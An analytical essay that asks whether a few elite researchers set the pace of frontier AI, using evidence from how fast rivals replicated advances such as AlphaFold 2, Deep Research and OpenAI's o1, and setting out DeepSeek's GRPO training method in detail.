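# Rapid replication of frontier AI advances as evidence on whether key researchers are scarce

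## The claim that a few researchers set the pace, and the argument against it

Some executives, recruiters and journalists say that a few dozen or a few hundred researchers set the pace of progress in the most capable AI systems. Others answer that rival companies reproduce each major advance within months, which would be hard to explain if any small group were indispensable. The two sides are often arguing about different claims, because "scarce" can mean that certain people are indispensable to one company or to the whole field.

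### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the best level available at the time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models are mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives enormous quantities of text and predicts each next fragment, or token. After each batch of predictions, the training program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Later stages, called post-training, use worked examples and rewards for good answers to turn the text predictor into a system that follows instructions, writes code or reasons through a problem at length.

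Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, testing or running models. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would occupy roughly ten thousand modern AI chips for two or three weeks. Besides chips, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists the costs of memory, networking, data centres, electricity, cooling, engineering labour and repeated experimentation. The experiments matter here because they make compute necessary for research as well as for the finished product, since a lab makes many smaller runs to compare designs before it commits to a full-size one.

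Data means text, code, images and, increasingly, practice problems with checkable answers. Good data is scarce, but a seller can license the same data to every lab, as CTech noted in *Why humans are the most valuable commodity*. An engineer who joins Meta, by contrast, no longer works for their previous employer.

Research staff decide how to use compute and data. Kopytoff (2025), in *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence*, describes the most sought-after scientists as the people who oversee the training of general-purpose models, fine-tune them and make them easier to build products on. Chinese researchers use the word "recipe" for their combined decisions about model size, data proportions, training route and tricks. One complete experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan in compute, or even more than a hundred million, according to Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*,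 an article on the Chinese hiring war. A wrong choice can therefore cost more than several researchers earn in a year, and much of what experienced researchers know is which choices were wrong.

### Who says that people are scarce, and in what words

On 8 August 2025, Andrew Sorkin of CNBC asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, how small the group of very highly paid researchers was and what its members knew that others did not. Altman answered, as Ma (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, that companies were betting on "a handful of algorithmic ideas" still to be found on the way to superintelligence, and on a "medium-sized handful of people who can figure them out". He called this a bet and a hope, but he thought the pool of capable people was "much bigger than people think", with probably many thousands whom OpenAI could find and tens or hundreds of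 thousands in the world.

Altman had a motive to make his researchers sound replaceable, since by his account Meta was offering some of them $100 million or more. But his two numbers also refer to different groups, the handful of people whom companies expect to find the missing ideas and the thousands who could do the work if someone located and equipped them.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued for small elite teams since mid-2025, though the numbers he gives vary. The Stack reported that on an earnings call that July he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head". Siegler quotes him speaking to The Information, a technology news site, of "50 or 70 or whatever it is, top researchers". On a podcast with Rowan Cheung in September 2025, he said "50 to 100 people", according to Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg said there are very few 'seats on the boat'*.

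By June 2026, Zuckerberg's estimate of how many people were needed had shrunk to "a dozen or a couple dozen people". Çıtak (2026), in *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs*, reported this as a general view about AI, and Zuckerberg did phrase it that way. But The Executive Brief's *Zuckerberg says breakthroughs need a dozen elite AI researchers, not hundreds* shows that he was talking about Biohub at the time, the nonprofit medical research organisation he has with Priscilla Chan. A team that applies AI to biology may need fewer people than one that trains a frontier model from scratch.

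Zuckerberg's latest statement comes from an October 2026 joint interview with Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI lab, transcribed in Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026). Zuckerberg recalled a memo that Wang had sent him in the spring of 2025, before joining Meta. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that, by Zuckerberg's account, the memo's first principle was that "you don't need a lot of people" and that the density of talent is what counts.

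Nearly all of these claims are about how many people one lab should put on its core team. A lab could need only fifty researchers even if there were fifty thousand good candidates. Zuckerberg came closest to a claim about the supply of researchers on the ACCESS podcast in September 2025, when he said of fitting a whole project in one's head that "there aren't many people who can do that" (quoted in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*).

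The estimates of "a few hundred" do concern supply, but most are poorly sourced. Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, wrote for Euronews in May that "perhaps only a few hundred people" can build frontier systems at scale, and gave no source. CTech used almost the same words in 2025, also without a source. The Blaze quotes a lower figure from the entrepreneur Naveen Rao, who says "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train cutting-edge models. The most concrete numbers come from China. In Wallstreetcn's article, a headhunter named York estimated that 200 people there can lead large-scale pretraining, and a recruiter at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, recalled a 2024 target list with a few hundred names at most. The recruiter's figure is at least based on an actual list, but such a list covers people who already have a track record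 and leaves out anyone who could acquire one.

Few people have a record of directing large training runs, partly because few have had access to enough chips. Only a handful of companies own ten thousand chips, so experience of training at that scale exists only there, and only a few people at those companies have ever directed a run. This makes the shortage of experts harder to separate from the shortage of compute than it appears in the public argument.

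High pay is weaker evidence that a researcher is indispensable than it looks. Zuckerberg told The Information that a company about to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do whatever it takes to get the best researchers. If a researcher makes a $100 billion cluster one per cent more useful than the next candidate would, hiring that researcher is worth an extra billion dollars to the employer, even though the next candidate is nearly as good. Some of the pay may also be for information. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run.

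### Scarce for one lab, or scarce for the field

Lab-level scarcity means that a lab cannot make or match an advance without particular people. Field-level scarcity means that the whole field would slow markedly if a few hundred people, spread across many labs, stopped working. Either kind can exist without the other.

Lab-level scarcity can exist without scarcity across the field. Suppose that only five people at one lab know how to keep a very large training run stable, and all five resign. The lab's next model comes out a year late, but the field as a whole barely slows down, because five rival labs have such people of their own and thousands of engineers elsewhere could learn the job.

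Suppose that 300 experts work at six labs, fifty at each, and that any of them could do any other's job. If ten left one lab, the remaining forty could still match whatever the rivals produced, so no lab depends on any particular person. But if all 300 stopped working, nobody could do the work until newcomers had learned it. In this case field-level scarcity is true, even though the labs would keep matching one another within months while the 300 kept working.

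Meta fell behind while the rest of the field kept advancing. A Meta executive told Big Technology that by the time of Llama 4, the model family the company released in April 2025, it had none of the "pathfinding" (exploratory research) that other labs had kept going. It was therefore behind on reasoning and on mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. On this account, Meta lacked a research programme, which is not quite the same as lacking particular individuals. Meta responded by replacing much of the team and raising capital spending from $72.2 billion in 2025 to an expected $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, the new lab's first model that Meta calls frontier-class. Because the people and the budget changed together, we can't tell which change led to the recovery.

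*Pathways to AGI* (2026) comes closest to a scholarly statement of the field-level claim. It traces the technical lineages of frontier AI to a small number of institutions and "a limited number of people". Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes labs that hire "from the same small pool of researchers". Neither shows what would happen without those researchers, and a field can stop depending on the few people who founded it.

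### The argument from fast replication

Some writers doubt that it matters much who the researchers are. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that AI agents able to fully replace human workers are inevitable, and that a company can only choose whether to hasten them or wait for others to build them. Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* makes the more moderate argument that the most consequential advances of modern science have been collective, and that strong institutions are a better investment than any single individual.

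Others hold both views. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang observe that every few months a leading American lab releases a new best model and a Chinese model soon follows close behind. They also attribute AI's advances to the world's elite researchers.

The case from speed, which people often illustrate with the few months between OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and DeepSeek's R1, runs as follows when set out in full:

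- Premise 1: If particular people were indispensable, labs without them would be slow to match their advances.
- Premise 2: Labs without them matched those advances within months.
- Premise 3: They did so independently.
- Conclusion: Those people were not indispensable.
- Further inference: Ideas are abundant, and compute is the binding input.

The argument needs Premise 3 because a lab can replicate an advance quickly by learning from the researchers it lacked, for example by hiring one of their colleagues or training on their model's answers. In that case, those researchers may have been indispensable to both labs. Premises 1 and 2 may seem to be enough for the conclusion, since a claim that implies something false is itself false, but Premise 1 is not believable unless Premise 3 rules this possibility out.

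Premise 1 needs a standard for "slow". Six months could be either fast or slow unless we know how long rivals take to match an advance when the first group had rare people, and how long they take when it did not. The premise also needs some account of how much rivals learn just from knowing that an advance is possible.

Testing Premise 2 requires knowing when each lab had its result, and whether the second model could do what the first could or only resembled it on a few tests. It also requires staff lists, because the premise is about labs *without* the people in question. If the few hundred researchers are spread over all the leading labs, one leading lab matching another's advance is evidence against scarcity at the lab level but not at the field level. Evidence against field-level scarcity would require a match by a lab that employs none of them.

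Evidence for Premise 3 is the hardest to get because the premise concerns what did not happen. To check it, a reader would want the employment histories of the second team, the dates of the papers it read, and some assurance that it used neither leaked methods nor the first lab's model outputs. Labs publish little of this information.

The binding input is the one whose increase would speed up progress most, because the others are in sufficient supply. Showing that particular researchers are replaceable does not show that compute is the binding input, because replaceable researchers can still be too few. That would take evidence that labs speed up when they get more compute with the same staff, but hardly speed up when they get more staff with the same compute. According to The Executive Brief, Zuckerberg said in June 2026 that every lab "probably feels compute-constrained" and praised very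 small teams in the same conversation, evidently seeing no conflict between the two views.

Others in the industry put more weight on people. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia, says large clusters alone are insufficient and calls talent "the unlock" to new breakthroughs. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, made a narrower point in an interview published by Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He said that a model that writes far more code than a person does not make a researcher a hundred times more productive, because the work still gets stuck where the model's judgement is poor. If he is right, the labs are held back partly by the lack of a kind of skill that more chips have not yet supplied.

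## What counts as replication, as independent and as fast

Premises 2 and 3 depend on the terms "matched", "independently" and "within months", which people use loosely. The number of months, for example, depends on which two dates you count between.

### Matching a score, a capability or a method

Replication means that a second group produces a capability or method that another group has already produced. The easiest thing to match is a score on one benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. A single score can be misleading, as figures in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) show. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained several smaller models to imitate its reasoning model R1. One of them, with 7 billion parameters, nearly matched R1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, scoring 92.8 per cent to R1's 97.3 while using a fifth as many parameters per token.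 On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 49.1 per cent to R1's 71.5.

To match a capability, a model has to do about as well as the first lab's model across many kinds of task, including some its developers did not prepare for. Premise 2 requires this kind of match. The second lab can use a different method from the first, since a lab that reaches the same capability that way has done so without the people who knew the original method.

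Rebuilding a method takes further work even for someone who already has the capability. DeepSeek published R1's weights (the trained values of its parameters) in January 2025, so anyone with enough hardware could download the capability. But *Reliable 'reasoning' AI agents may be just around the corner* (Meyer, 2025) reported that DeepSeek only outlined its training recipe and kept back the datasets. Within days Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started Open-R1 to fill in the gaps. About two weeks after R1's release, the project had working code for DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning algorithm, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, but it was still assembling the practice problems. Outsiders could run R1 well before they could make a similar model, and labs compete for the researchers who can make the next one.

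### Cottier's four routes

Ben Cottier set out a more formal scheme in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, and eight models like it. He distinguishes four routes by which a model or an idea gets from one group to another:

- Open publication: the developers make the model, code, data or idea public, or allow someone else to.
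- Replication: a second group trains a model with an identical architecture from random starting parameters, and its performance on the same benchmarks differs from the original's by no more than 2 per cent.
- Incremental research: a group makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a result that is as good or better.
- Multiple discovery: two groups come up with the same idea or result independently.

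Cottier's criterion is strict. It excludes groups that adjust the published model, because training must start from random weights, and groups that design their own architecture. A lab can also block replication by keeping its architecture secret. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could knowingly replicate o1 by this criterion, however good their own reasoning model was.

The definition of replication can change the measured time by more than a year. Seven months after GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, but Cottier classes it as incremental research rather than replication. By his count, the first successful replication was Meta's OPT-175B, which took 23 months. People who argue from fast replication use the term in a wider sense that includes Gopher.

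Incremental research and multiple discovery are hard to tell apart from outside. If two similar models appear four months apart, the second team may have built on the first team's work, or both teams may have built independently on the same older papers.

### How much help the second group had

A replication is less independent the more help the group had from the original work. A group that has never heard of the first result is fully independent. Another group may know only that someone has succeeded. A third may have a written description, which could be a few conference slides or a full paper with code. A fourth may have access to the first model, and either train on its outputs (distillation) or call it while their own system runs. A fifth may have hired people who did the original work and remember what they tried that failed. This order from most to least independent is rough, because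 a good paper can teach more about a method than many model outputs, and a lab may have several kinds of help at once.

A replication counts as independent if the second group used neither the first group's people nor its unpublished knowledge, code or model outputs. A group that works from a public paper still qualifies, but its success supports a weaker conclusion than success without one, because carrying out a published idea doesn't show that the group would have had the idea itself.

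Just knowing that something works helps a rival a lot. Suppose a lab thinks a new training method has a 20 per cent chance of working, and that even a sound method fails half the time on the first serious attempt because of bugs or bad settings. If the lab tries the method once and fails, the chance that the method is sound falls to about 11 per cent (0.1 divided by 0.9), and the managers will probably give the chips to another project. But a lab that has seen a competitor's working model knows that, if it has guessed the method correctly, the fault must be in its own attempt, so it keeps looking for the mistake.

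Once one lab has a breakthrough, the others see that it is possible and put far more effort into it. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier that Roger Bannister broke in May 1954 and John Landy broke 46 days later. Cottier's case studies fit this account. He judged that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3, but had not built one because they did not realise how useful it would be. So a follower's speed can come partly from the leader's work, even when nobody changed jobs and nothing leaked.

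### Three ways to measure the delay

Release lag is the time between the public releases of the first model and the matching one. It is the easiest of the three lags to find out, and nearly everyone who says "within months" means this one. Research lag is the time between the first group getting the result internally and the second group doing so. Counterfactual delay is how much later the advance would have arrived if the first group had not existed. Although nobody can observe it, it matters most for whether that group was indispensable to the field.

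An invented example shows how much they can differ. Lab A finds a new technique and holds it back for eight months of testing. Lab B starts work on the day it sees Lab A's product. Lab C has been moving slowly towards the same technique by another path.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2030 | Lab A has the technique working internally |
| 1 October 2030 | Lab A releases a model that uses it, and Lab B starts work |
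| 1 December 2030 | Lab B has the technique working internally |
| 1 January 2031 | Lab B releases its matching model |
| 1 April 2032 | Lab C would have released the first such model if Lab A had never existed |

The release lag is three months, from October to January. The research lag is ten months, from February to December. The counterfactual delay is eighteen months, because Lab B would not have tried without Lab A's product, and the public would have waited for Lab C. The research lag makes Lab B look slower than it was, because Lab B needed only two months of work and didn't know for the other eight that there was anything to match.

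Now suppose Lab B had been working on the technique all along and would have released its model on 1 January 2031 whatever Lab A did. The release lag is still three months, but the counterfactual delay is now three months instead of eighteen. You can't tell from the release dates alone which of these histories occurred.

Labs do hold results back. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by about nine, partly to put off wide access to a powerful model. Cottier's seven-month lag for Gopher runs from GPT-3's publication to December 2020, when DeepMind produced Gopher. DeepMind did not publish until December 2021, so the release lag was about nineteen months. The research lag was probably eleven months or more, since OpenAI had GPT-3 for some time before publishing it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably also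 finished o1, a more recent model, some time before announcing it.

Whether a replication counts as fast depends partly on how long the work must take. If an advance needs a new full-size training run, which Epoch AI estimates takes roughly three months, even a lab that learned the method on release day would lag by about that long. A release lag of three or four months therefore leaves almost no time to work out the method. A shorter lag means that the second lab either had started before the release or could add the advance to a model it already had.

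### AlphaFold 2 in seven months

Biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape a protein folds into from the sequence of smaller molecules in its chain. Physics Today reported that at the CASP14 contest in November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could often place most of a protein's atoms to within an angstrom, which is less than the length of a chemical bond. On 15 July 2021, a mostly academic team led from David Baker's institute at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came close to matching its accuracy. Epoch AI uses RoseTTAFold as an example of how quickly outsiders can rebuild a frontier lab's breakthrough.

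RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. On TM-score, which measures how well a predicted shape fits the true one, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2, according to values Epoch AI read off a published chart. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes RoseTTAFold as "still not as good as AlphaFold2", though clearly better than the other leading entries from the contest. The paper suggests limited hardware as one possible reason for the gap with AlphaFold 2. The team's machines had too little memory to train the models on large proteins whole, so the team used pieces totalling 260 amino acids. DeepMind also reported using several graphics chips for days on a single prediction, whereas RoseTTAFold made one pass that took about ten minutes on one chip, after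 a longer database search.

The team did not rebuild DeepMind's method, because DeepMind had not yet published it. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist, wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the details were thin. But the team did have more than the news of success. According to Baek and colleagues, DeepMind had described five ideas at the contest:

- feeding in the raw sequences of related proteins
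- using attention, which lets the network relate distant parts of the chain
- passing information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances
- refining the three-dimensional coordinates directly
- training the whole system as one piece

The academics tried many ways of combining these, then added a third track of their own that works on the three-dimensional structure alongside the other two. By Cottier's criterion, this is not a replication. It is better described as a near-match in capability by a team that had an outline of the method but none of DeepMind's code.

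Baker's group, which built RoseTTAFold, was one of the few best in protein modelling and had come second to DeepMind at CASP14. RoseTTAFold is therefore good evidence that a strong team could get near AlphaFold 2 without DeepMind's staff once it had an outline of the method, but poor evidence that the field could do without its few best groups.

The seven months run from the contest to the journal paper. An independent testing service had been scoring RoseTTAFold since 15 May, so the academics had a working system within five and a half months of the contest. But DeepMind must have had AlphaFold 2 working by the summer of 2020, when entrants submitted their predictions, so the research lag was closer to ten months. If the lag is measured between publications of the methods, it was zero, because DeepMind and the academics published their papers on the same day.

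Without DeepMind's work, the delay may have been much longer than any of these. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi (2021) estimated that academic researchers would have needed at least five or six more years to reach AlphaFold 2 on their own. He had reviewed DeepMind's papers before publication, and thought many of the new ideas in them had nothing to do with computing power. He had earlier guessed ten years and a friend had guessed two, so the estimate is uncertain. He also warned against judging the academics' pace by RoseTTAFold, because it came after DeepMind's demonstration. He preferred to judge it by their improvement between the 2018 and 2020 contests, though much of that improvement also came from the first AlphaFold.

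His estimate covers academia only, and another company might have got there sooner. Researchers at Facebook had developed one of AlphaFold 2's components, apparently at the same time as DeepMind. Still, if he is even roughly right, an advance that took seven months to replicate would have arrived several years later without DeepMind. The title of Endpoints News' *'They have shown that this is not some impossible thing'* suggests part of the explanation, which is that other researchers now knew the problem could be solved.

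### Deep Research in 24 hours

On 2 February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for five to thirty minutes and writes a report with citations. Two days later Hugging Face released Open Deep Research. An in-house team had built it as a 24-hour challenge, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Hugging Face Clones OpenAI's Deep Research In 24 Hours*. Futurism took the release as a sign of "just how replaceable OpenAI's AI tools have become".

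The comparison rested on one benchmark, GAIA, whose questions require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. OpenAI's agent scored 67.36 per cent and the open version 55.15, which is respectable for a day's work but does not match OpenAI's result. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the best earlier system at 63.64, so the open version may not have reached even the previous record, although its makers called it the best entry that took a single attempt at each question.

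The score matters less than what the team built. Hugging Face says the 55 per cent result was "powered by o1", which is OpenAI's model. The team wrote the software that lets the model open web pages, scroll, handle files and run calculations. OpenAI's own agent ran on a version of o1's successor, o3, which was not yet publicly available, as *Agents Go Deep* notes. OpenAI had trained that version by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks until it could plan a search and backtrack when a lead failed.

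So the open version is not an independent replication, because it relied for its reasoning on a model that OpenAI's researchers had made. It does show that good engineers, whom nobody had called scarce, can write the software around such a model very quickly once they have seen the product, even though OpenAI had disclosed little about how its own version worked.

It isn't clear that OpenAI was first. Google had released a product with the same name in December 2024, and an open-source program called gpt-researcher was doing similar automated search in 2023. If Google's product counts as the first, OpenAI followed about two months later.

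## Reasoning models after OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's o1, the model behind Hugging Face's copy of Deep Research, is the most common example in the argument from fast replication. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. By the end of February 2025, seven other companies had released reasoning models.

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. This working, called a chain of thought, can run to thousands of tokens and may include false starts, checks and second attempts. Ordinary chat models can also work through a problem when asked. As Synthesis AI recounts, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google found in May 2022 that adding "let's think step by step" to a question was enough to improve the answers. With reasoning models, developers go further and train the model to produce working that ends in the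 right answer.

They do this mainly by reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can mark, such as maths questions with a numerical answer or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to write out the solutions by hand. The gains can be large. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, reports results on AIME 2024, a contest for strong American high school students. With one attempt at each question, the ordinary model GPT-4o solved about one in ten and o1 solved about three in four.

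### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

OpenAI has never published its training method for o1, so the fullest account of how to make such a model comes from DeepSeek. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models: R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and R1, the finished product. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had gone through pretraining but no post-training. In outline, each training step went like this:

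1. The program took 32 questions and put each into a short template, which asked for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. They differed because the program chose each token partly at random.
3. Fixed rules scored every answer. An answer earned an accuracy reward if its final result was correct and an equally weighted format reward if the tags were in place. Nothing scored the quality of the reasoning.
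4. The program compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other 15 answers to the same question. This gave the answer's "advantage".
5. The program adjusted the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

DeepSeek calls the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), after the comparison within the group. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

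Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers to a question, all correctly formatted, and only the first is right. Counting the accuracy reward alone, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Including the format reward would change nothing, because it would raise all four rewards equally.

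If three of the four had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success on a hard question therefore gets more weight than a routine one on an easy question. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore works only on a base model that already gets some hard questions right.

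The size of each adjustment comes from maximising

J = average over i of [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ ]

ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. In the example, raising ρ₁ above 1 makes the right answer more likely and increases J. The clip function removes any further benefit once ρ₁ passes 1 + ε, so one lucky answer can't change the model too much. Dᵢ estimates how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

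An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second model of about the same size to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and compute. But when DeepSeek compared the two on maths problems, PPO came close to GRPO when carefully tuned, so a rival that didn't know about GRPO could have managed with PPO.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, with a jump at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. Its answers grew longer although no rule rewarded length, and more of them included checks and changes of approach. DeepSeek did not use another AI model as the judge because long training against such a judge tends to produce answers that score well without being right.

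R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples. It then ran a second round of reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on a broader mix of data, and ran a last round that also rewarded helpfulness. These steps barely changed the AIME score, from 77.9 to 79.8, but raised the score on an instruction-following test from 46.6 to 83.3. The simple procedure in the list above was therefore enough to produce nearly all of R1's skill at contest maths.

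### Five months of releases

The table gives release dates and scores on AIME 2024 with a single attempt per question. Most of the scores are the developers' own.

| Release date | Model | Developer | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 0 | 44.6 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 | 52.5 |
| 27 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 76 | 50.0 |
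| 5 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 84 | 74.4 |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 98 | 35.5 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 | 79.8 |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 130 | 77.5 |
| 21 January 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (update) | Google | 131 | 73.3 |
| 17 February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 158 | – |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 165 | – |

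xAI and Anthropic appear by date only, because rivals had already matched o1's AIME score before either company released its model.

The first model to match o1-preview was DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview, announced 69 days after o1-preview's release. DeepSeek (2024) claimed "o1-preview-level performance on AIME & MATH". *Reasoning Revealed* reports that the model beat o1-preview on both tests, scoring 52.5 per cent against 44.6 on AIME and 91.6 against 85.5 on MATH. But R1-Lite-Preview led the other models on only three of the six benchmarks that DeepSeek listed. According to *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a forum post from the day of the launch, it was weaker than o1-preview on everything except maths and coding.

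Alibaba's QwQ was just as uneven. It scored 65.2 per cent on the GPQA science questions, well below o1-preview's 73.3, and Qwen, the Alibaba team that built it, warned of reasoning that went in circles and of weak common sense. Google's first Flash Thinking model was the same type of product as o1-preview but scored lower on AIME. According to *Gemini Thinks Faster*, an update a month later more than doubled its AIME score, from 35.5 to 73.3.

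R1 matched o1 much more closely. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat the full o1 on five of eleven benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, o1's December version scores 141 and R1 scores 139. R1 trailed by more on the individual tests in Epoch AI's comparison, with 53 per cent to o1's 73 on a maths test and 69 to 83 on questions about long stories. So R1 came near o1 in general capability, but was not ahead of it in maths, despite its higher AIME scores.

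R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview and 46 days after the full o1. The longer figure is a fairer measure of how long R1 took, because OpenAI published the full model's scores on 12 September, when it released o1-preview, and rivals knew from then on what they had to match.

Reinforcement learning starts from a base model, which every large lab already had, so a lab could have started work on the day of OpenAI's announcement and released a preview by late November. Pandaily's *Follow-Up On OpenAI, China's o1-Class Reasoning Models Are Being Introduced* (2025) adds a specialised maths model from Moonshot in November and a reasoning model from StepFun, another Chinese company, on 16 January. The releases came close together, which fits that account but would also fit several labs having worked on the idea for a year from the same published papers.

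Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day as DeepSeek's R1 and reached almost the same AIME score, but Moonshot used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm and penalized needlessly long answers. According to Pandaily, Moonshot, like DeepSeek, did without the more complicated techniques that many people expected. Neither team could have copied the other's paper, since both appeared at about the same time, which makes it hard to argue that the method depended on the insight of a few people at DeepSeek.

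The order of the releases also suggests that the labs with the most sought-after researchers are not always the fastest. Anthropic, which few would call short of talent, took more than twice as long as DeepSeek to release a reasoning model, though its managers may have had other priorities.

### What the followers had to go on

Most of the ideas behind R1-Zero were public before o1. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues described the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR. They had a model write out its reasoning for many questions, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated the process. R1-Zero applies the same idea on a far larger scale and also learns from its wrong answers.

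In May 2023, OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which describes a different approach called process supervision. OpenAI used about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in maths solutions to train a second model that could pick out sound solutions. Four of the paper's ten authors are among the 21 people whom OpenAI lists as o1's "foundational contributors". A rival who studied the published work of OpenAI's reasoning researchers would therefore have had good reason to try process supervision, which DeepSeek tried and dropped.

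DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, in a paper on a small maths model called DeepSeekMath. In those experiments, a trained model supplied the rewards. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced that reward model with fixed rules and ran the process for thousands of steps on a much bigger base model. In August 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that extra computation at the time of answering (test-time compute) could, on some problems, let a small model outperform one 14 times its size.

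The press had also been reporting on OpenAI's project. In November 2023, during the board's brief removal of Sam Altman, Reuters reported that a system called Q* could solve school-level maths problems. In July 2024 it reported that the project was now called Strawberry, and that a source had likened it to STaR. So two months before the launch, rivals who followed the news could have known to reread the STaR paper.

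At the launch, OpenAI said that it had trained o1 by large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. It also published several complete chains of thought from o1-preview, and graphs showing that o1's AIME score climbed steadily with more training and with more time to answer. The graphs may have been the most useful of these disclosures, because rivals could see from them that putting more compute into this kind of training would continue to improve results.

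OpenAI withheld o1's size and the algorithm, rewards and practice problems used to train it. It also showed users only a summary of the model's chains of thought, and gave "competitive advantage" as one reason. The system card, a safety report published with the full o1, describes the training data only in broad categories (OpenAI, 2024).

These gaps slowed outsiders down somewhat. Many guessed that o1 searched through a tree of partial solutions, as game-playing programs do. Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) that researchers had been "staring at potentially misleading blog posts". DeepSeek tried tree search and abandoned it. By January, Lambert thought the evidence pointed to an ordinary language model trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. He took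 R1 as further proof that training recipes rarely protect a lab for long, because the knowledge usually gets out through a leak or a demonstration that something works.

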